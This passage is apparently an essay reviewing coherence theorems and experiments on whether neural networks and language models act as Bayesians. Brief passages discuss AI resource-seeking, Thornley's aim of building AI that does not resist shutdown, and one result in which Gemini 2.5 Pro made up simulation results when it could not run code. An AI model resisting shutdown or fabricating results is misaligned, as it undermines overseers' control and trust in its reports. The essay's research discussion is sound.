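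If we knew less about the prior but knew that the system's beliefs were accurate, we could expect it to do well by its own standards wherever good information is available, though we would still need to know its goals. If those goals concerned distant outcomes that money or computing power would help bring about, we could expect it to gather these resources even if we didn't know exactly what it wanted. Arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous rely heavily on this last assumption about goals, but a system can be highly capable without meeting it. A chess engine can beat every human while considering only legal chess moves.

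### The dispute over coherence theorems

In 2023, Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite in these debates establishes what the argument needs, which is that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He went through the usual candidates. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms about preferences and aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's credences. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from conditions on degrees of belief and doesn't involve preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

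Several people replied that this was a dispute about words. They said that every theorem has assumptions and that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. One compared the argument to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because one of them has a questionable premise. Another proved a small theorem: an agent willing to pay to move from A to B and from B to C can lose money if it is also willing to move from C back to A for free. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than a requirement to maximize expected utility.

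The critics are right that the theorems exist and bear on coherence. But Thornley's narrow definition fits the four-step argument, because that argument is supposed to start from dominance alone. If completeness is an extra premise, anyone making the argument has to explain why capable AI will satisfy it.

One commenter offered a money pump as the explanation, meaning a series of swaps that leaves an agent with preferential gaps worse off. Thornley had already pointed out that an agent that remembers what it turned down can refuse the last swap. Another commenter replied that, after enough choices, such an agent would look as if it had complete preferences. Petersen proved that some gaps can survive any number of choices, which limits this reply.

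The question matters to Thornley because he wants to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If dominance required complete preferences, this approach would fail for sufficiently capable systems.

Yudkowsky gave a different argument for expected utility, which is that many theorems support it and no rival theory has similar support. This is some evidence, but the theorems aren't independent, because the main ones all assume some form of completeness.

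His own illustration of how departures from expected utility lead to dominated strategies also needs a further assumption. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No expected utility maximiser has both preferences, because the second choice is the first one preceded by a fair coin toss. Suppose someone with both preferences gets nothing if a coin lands heads, and gets whichever option a switch selects if it lands tails. The switch is set to the certain million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move it to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back, which leaves them two pennies worse off than if they had left the switch alone.

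The loss occurs because the person decides again after the toss. Someone who made a plan beforehand and kept to it would pay one penny, leave the switch on the gamble and have the 45% chance they wanted. No other plan dominates this one. Critics of expected utility have made the related point that the usual arguments assume an agent stops caring about possibilities once an observation has ruled them out. An agent that commits to a whole plan doesn't have to accept that assumption.

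### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, answer Shah's objection by limiting what the agent may care about. In their set-up, the agent moves from state to state, each action has a known result, and only the state at the end has any value. ("State" here means the current condition of the world, which the agent can change, unlike a state in Wald's sense.)

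Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it could end in the office but doesn't, so if the policy is optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the office. The same reasoning starting from the office shows that the office must be worth at least as much as the kitchen, so the two must be worth the same. This applies to every pair of rooms, including the garage, so the policy is optimal only if the robot is indifferent to which room it ends up in.

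The proof of the general theorem works backwards from the end. Let $V_T(s)$ be the value of ending in state $s$. The best value the agent can reach from $s$ at an earlier time $t$ is

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states it can move to next. If an optimal policy sometimes moves to X when it could have moved to Y, and sometimes moves to Y when it could have moved to X, then X and Y must have the same $V$. The final states that they lead to must then be equally valuable too. A policy can be optimal only for equal values exactly when a chain of such equalities links all the final states. If no such chain exists, one can put the states that must be equal into groups, rank the groups by the policy's choices and give higher values to higher groups.

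If the agent can also receive rewards along the way, the result no longer holds, because any policy can then be made optimal by rewarding each step it takes. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a substantial requirement when an agent is optimising something far from its current decision. Their proof involves no trades or money pumps, so the objection that nobody will try to exploit an AI doesn't apply. They add that the result extends to nearly optimal policies, for which inconsistent choices imply that two values are nearly equal.

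The theorem does show that the twitching robot isn't acting on preferences about the distant future. But it rules out less than one might expect. For example, a robot that stays in the kitchen or the office but leaves the garage for the kitchen is acting optimally if it likes the kitchen and office equally and dislikes the garage. A commenter also asked why a superintelligent system should belong to the class of agents that care only about outcomes in the distant future. The theorem assumes that agents belong to this class, so it gives no reason to think that a superintelligent system would.

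The theorem also doesn't support the claim that AI will have a prior, because the agent is never uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell say that hiding the current state from the agent "completely destroys the proof". They would like a version that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values.

### Choosing a successor

The April 2026 post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* tries not to start with something that is already an optimiser. It starts from two axioms instead of the utility function that Wald's theorem assumes.

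- *Consequentialism:* what the agent does depends only on the ordered list of lotteries that its actions lead to. An agent that always takes the first action on the list satisfies this, as does one that chooses at random.
- *Reflective stability:* whenever a leader could appoint a successor who would get the same results as the leader, the leader's choice must be as good as appointing that successor, in the sense that every outcome has the same chance.

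A simple case shows how the axioms conflict with arbitrary behaviour. Suppose a leader always takes the first option on any list, and so gets tea from the list "tea, coffee" and coffee from the list "coffee, tea". The leader must appoint a successor, who is equally likely to face either list. One candidate would choose as the leader does, which gives an even chance of tea or coffee, and the other would always choose tea. The leader's own list is therefore "even chance, tea", and stability requires the leader to choose the even chance.

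In a second case, the successor is equally likely to face the list "tea, coffee" or a list on which every option is tea. The first candidate would choose coffee when it is available, which again gives an even chance of tea or coffee. The second would choose tea, as the leader would. The leader's list is still "even chance, tea", but now the leader must choose tea to be stable. A consequentialist must make the same choice from the same list, so this leader can't be stable in both cases.

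The general proof uses the hyperplane theorem again. Each lottery is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. In each scenario, an arrow runs from the leader's choice to every other available lottery. An argument like the one about tea and coffee shows that no two of these arrows can point in opposite directions. The arrows also form a convex set, so a hyperplane through zero separates them from their mirror images. The direction at right angles to this hyperplane gives a utility for each outcome, and the leader always picks the lottery that lies furthest in that direction. If several lotteries tie, further hyperplanes inside the first one break the tie.

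In Wald's proof, the coordinates are risks in different states, so the hyperplane's weights form a prior. Here the coordinates are probabilities of outcomes, so the weights are utilities. The method works only with finitely many outcomes.

In the comments, one reader objected that the first axiom is either trivial or false, depending on what counts as an outcome. If "I climbed the mountain" is part of the outcome, any agent can satisfy the axiom. If outcomes include only later consequences, someone who climbs for the sake of climbing violates it. The author replied that the theorem requires every action to be able to lead to every outcome, so actions have to be something like signals to the muscles, with climbing the mountain as a result. The author conceded that the theorem fails if outcomes include the actions themselves, and that people are not consequentialists in this sense. An AI system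 that refuses to lie whatever the results, because it objects to lying itself, would fall outside the theorem for the same reason.

The author also doubts that real agents choose successors often enough for the theorem to explain their behaviour. It might explain more if choosing a thought, such as a plan, resembles choosing the agent one will be a moment later. But thinking takes effort and changes an agent's predictions, and real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves.

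That last difference matters most for the claim that AI must act like a Bayesian. The theorem assumes that the agent is given the probability of every scenario and outcome in advance, and that the scenario is independent of the successor. It could therefore help justify the averaging that Wald took for granted when chances are known, but it doesn't provide a prior for the leader.

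## Do trained AI systems act like Bayesians?

The dominance argument leaves open which prior a capable AI system will act on. The argument from training identifies this prior as the frequencies of the system's training tasks, because minimising average loss pushes the system towards the Bayes rule for those frequencies. Experimenters who choose the frequencies can therefore test the argument by working out what the Bayes rule would do and checking whether the system does it.

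Researchers have tested three claims:

- Neural networks match a Bayesian's choices on the kinds of task they met in training.
- They also match a Bayesian's choices on new kinds of task.
- They represent a posterior distribution internally.

### From average loss to a posterior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for prediction. Training picks a source $\theta$ with frequency $P(\theta)$, and the source produces a sequence $\tau$, such as a run of coin tosses, with probability $P(\tau \mid \theta)$. The predictor sees one symbol at a time and doesn't know the source. Multiplying its forecasts for the successive symbols gives the probability $\pi(\tau)$ that it assigned to the whole sequence. Under log loss, its expected loss is

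$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta) \ln \pi(\tau) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \ln \pi(\tau),$$

where $P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau \mid \theta)$ is how often $\tau$ occurs in training overall.

The best predictor is the one with $\pi = P$. To see why, subtract its loss from any other predictor's, and use the fact that $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$:

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau) \ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{P(\tau)} \;\ge\; \sum_\tau \big(P(\tau) - \pi(\tau)\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

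The sums cover the sequences that can occur in training. The last step holds because the $P(\tau)$ add up to 1 and the $\pi(\tau)$ to at most 1. The difference is zero only if the two predictors agree on all these sequences.

If $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols so far, the best predictor's forecast for the next symbol is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

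This is the *posterior predictive distribution*, the average of the sources' forecasts weighted by their posterior probabilities.

Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 start with heads, and about 400 of those come from the second coin. The next toss is also heads in about 340 of the 500 (80% of 400 plus 20% of 100). After one head, a predictor that matches this frequency gives heads a 68% chance on the next toss, and so does a Bayesian who starts with even odds on the two coins. A network trained on these sequences can learn this forecast without applying Bayes's theorem, because the training data already contain the right frequencies.

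The prior therefore depends on the training data. Ortega and colleagues point out that the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 5, or with 29 if it follows a certain fourth-degree polynomial. A network trained on far more counting sequences than such polynomials would favour 5.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the best predictor, that training finds it, and that the true source was among those in training. On a new coin that always lands heads, the best predictor for the two original coins will level off at an 80% probability of heads. The result also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that produce agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity, unlike those produced by minimising average loss.

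### Small networks and exact Bayesians

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They used ten prediction tasks and four tasks that involved choosing between two slot machines, all simple enough for them to calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour exactly. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used new odds drawn from a fixed prior. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agent. Ten training runs on each task produced much the same behaviour.

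This is good evidence for the claim about training tasks, but the conditions were favourable. The networks were large enough to represent the optimal policy, and training reached it. Mikulik and colleagues note that either condition may fail in more complex cases.

They also compared the networks' memories with the information an exact Bayesian needs to keep. For coin tosses, this is just the number of heads and tails. They could translate a network's memory into the Bayesian's and recover the right forecasts. Translating in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks stored unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in different states.

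The match between memories is weaker evidence for an internal posterior than it may seem, because untrained networks often matched the Bayesian's memory about as well as trained ones did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this happens because a large random network keeps a nearly complete record of its inputs, which is enough to work out the counts.

### A different prior from the one in training

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which the argument predicts the wrong prior. The experimenters trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict outputs for new inputs from up to 16 examples. Each task had eight hidden coefficients that turned inputs into noisy outputs. The experimenters drew a fixed number of tasks from a normal distribution and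 trained the network on only those.

Two Bayes rules are relevant here. The loss is squared error, so the prediction under each rule is the mean of its posterior predictive distribution. The first rule has a prior that gives equal weight to the training tasks and none to any others, and by the derivation it has the lowest possible training loss. The second has the whole normal distribution as its prior and amounts to *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits coefficients while shrinking them towards zero.

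The difference is easier to see with one coefficient. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3, and a new task has a slope of 1.8. After many examples, ridge regression's estimate approaches 1.8, but the first rule's estimate approaches 1 because the rule gives weight only to the two training slopes, and 1 is closer.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first rule and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, the transformer moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the first rule, but its training loss was higher than the minimum.

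Too little training doesn't seem to explain the network's behavior. Extra training on the same tasks brought the network closer to ridge regression when there were more than about 33,000 tasks, and moved it further away when there were fewer than about 16,000. In a smaller network with a lower threshold, training for four times as long didn't move the threshold. The network also wasn't simply blurring the training tasks together, because it outperformed a Bayes rule that used a blurred version of the training prior.

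Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is correct relative to the training tasks. But the network still acted much like a Bayesian whose prior was the distribution that the experimenters had drawn those tasks from. When they used a differently shaped distribution, the network learned the Bayes rule for that one. The experiment suggests that a network's prior cannot be predicted from its training frequencies alone, and supports the claim that networks can match a Bayesian on new tasks.

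### Language models and coin tosses

Language models learn to predict text from a mixture of many sources. If the argument applies to them, they should infer from a prompt what kind of text they are reading and adjust their predictions accordingly. *In-context learning* appears to be an example of this. It is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the network's weights. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains it as a consequence of Bayes-optimality, because a Bayesian predictor adapts faster than any other on average over the training tasks.

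Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training data with their frequencies, so researchers can't calculate the Bayes rule directly. They can instead test for properties that Bayesian predictors have whatever their prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the *martingale property*. For data whose order doesn't matter, it requires that a forecast stay the same on average when the predictor generates more data itself and updates on them.

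The Bayesian with two coins has this property. After one head, the Bayesian's forecast for heads is 68%, and the Bayesian then imagines another toss. With probability 0.68 it is heads, and the forecast rises to about 76.5%. With probability 0.32 it is tails, and the forecast returns to 50%. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before. If the average changed, the predictor would be learning from data it had made up.

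Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin tosses to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released by 2023, and had the models continue the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over the next 25 tosses, though GPT-4 often didn't. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. Every model they tried on normally distributed numbers clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated from the Bayesian reference in other versions of the test. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

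A model that fails the test can't be using any prior under which the order of the tosses is irrelevant. It could still be Bayesian, because a Bayesian who suspects that the coin's bias will change can assign later tosses a different probability from the next one. Such predictions might be reasonable for a model trained on text that often changes direction. Passing the test is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian, since a predictor that always gives 30% also passes.

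Later results are more mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that language models often start with a biased prior for a coin but then broadly follow Bayesian updating. They attribute most of the remaining error to the priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families, trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions, and found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes's theorem.

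*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale test to multiple-choice questions by measuring how a model's answer probabilities change as it repeatedly takes in its own earlier answers. The probabilities drifted at first and then settled. Further training to reduce the drift made the models more consistent without making them less accurate.

### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn about a person from that person's choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then found out which one the user preferred. The 624 possible users differed in how much they cared about departure time, duration, stops and price. An exact Bayesian assistant initially treated all of them as equally likely.

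Most models barely improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three small models, one to recommend the flight the user really preferred and the other to copy the exact Bayesian's recommendations, including its mistakes.

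| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' real preferences | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no extra training | 45% | 51% |
| People (with 48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian | 58% | 81% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian's guesses than from the right answers, even though the guesses were often wrong, especially in the early rounds. This is surprising given the derivation, which implies that training on users' real preferences would also have produced the Bayesian's recommendations if it had reached the lowest possible average loss. But training used only 6,240 conversations. A user's choice in the first round depends largely on preferences that the assistant can't yet know, so it is a noisy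 training signal. The Bayesian's guess depends only on what the assistant has seen, which probably makes it easier to learn.

The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and to a shopping task with real products, which supports the claim about new tasks. However, the shopping task is too complex for a full Bayesian model to be practical, so the results there show that the recommendations improved, but not that they matched a Bayesian's.

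### Beliefs inside the model

A model can copy a Bayesian's recommendations without having a Bayesian's beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the two trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. The version that had learned from the Bayesian agreed with the exact Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time, and the other version 69%. When the first version disagreed, it tended to favour the Bayesian's second choice over the third.

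They first fitted *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate the Bayesian's beliefs about the user from the model's internal activity. The probes worked for both versions of the model, but better for the one that had learned from the Bayesian. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also changed the activity. They averaged the activity over conversations with users who had a strong preference about one feature, such as price, and blended that average into the middle layers during other conversations. If the model's recommendation depends on its beliefs about the user, it should change when the Bayesian's would and otherwise stay the same.

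The version that had learned from the Bayesian scored 77% on a measure that counts both kinds of case equally, while the other version scored 52%, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the answers. In the upper layers, probes could still read the beliefs, but altering the beliefs there no longer steered the recommendations.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also calculated the best recommendation exactly from the beliefs decoded by the probes. This raised agreement with the exact Bayesian only from 84% to 86% for the version that had learned from the Bayesian, but from 69% to 78% for the other version. The first version therefore made nearly full use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from inaccuracies in those beliefs.

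This is stronger evidence of an internal posterior than the comparison of memories in recurrent networks, because changing the supposed beliefs changed the choices. It goes beyond showing that the model acts as if it had a prior, though Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". The model had also learned to imitate a Bayesian on this same task, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such beliefs.

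### Reasoning, tools and separate conversations

Many of these experiments had models answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' answers with and without reasoning first. It tested Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 (both 2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 (both 2026). Stronger models existed when the results appeared in October 2026.

In one task, models had to choose among six experiments to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. The prompt gave the prior and all the relevant probabilities, so there was one correct posterior. Without reasoning, every model's answers were soon far from it. The models ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the correct posterior,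 and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein's class as well as the exact Bayesian did. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

A harder version required simulation to approximate the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this without a hint, but when it couldn't run code, it made up simulation results or used approximations that were too rough. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian.

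These results are good evidence that models can apply Bayes's theorem to unfamiliar problems. But the model was given a prior and asked to update it. A person with a textbook and a calculator could do the same without being Bayesian in their own decisions.

Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing models' own probabilities with a game of twenty questions about animals. They compared each model's beliefs about the animal with the beliefs implied by its own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal. When Gemma 4 31B used reasoning, its beliefs stayed mostly consistent with those estimates for up to ten questions.

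Consistent Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee good results. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that models made nearly Bayesian updates when evidence was presented in some ways, but used something more like a learned rule of thumb when it was presented in others. The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating from the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that those probabilities were wrong. If so, applying Bayes's theorem to them correctly carries the errors forward.

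Models are also much less consistent from one conversation to another. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about related future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95%. A coherent forecaster can't think this more likely than a rating of at least 90%. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke a law of probability in more than half the cases for almost every model and law tested, so a bettor could have used them to make a Dutch book. When all the questions were in one conversation, Gemini broke a law in only 10% of cases and Gemma in only one case out of 30. Gemma can keep a set of probabilities coherent when the questions are in the same conversation, but no single prior accounts for its answers in separate ones.
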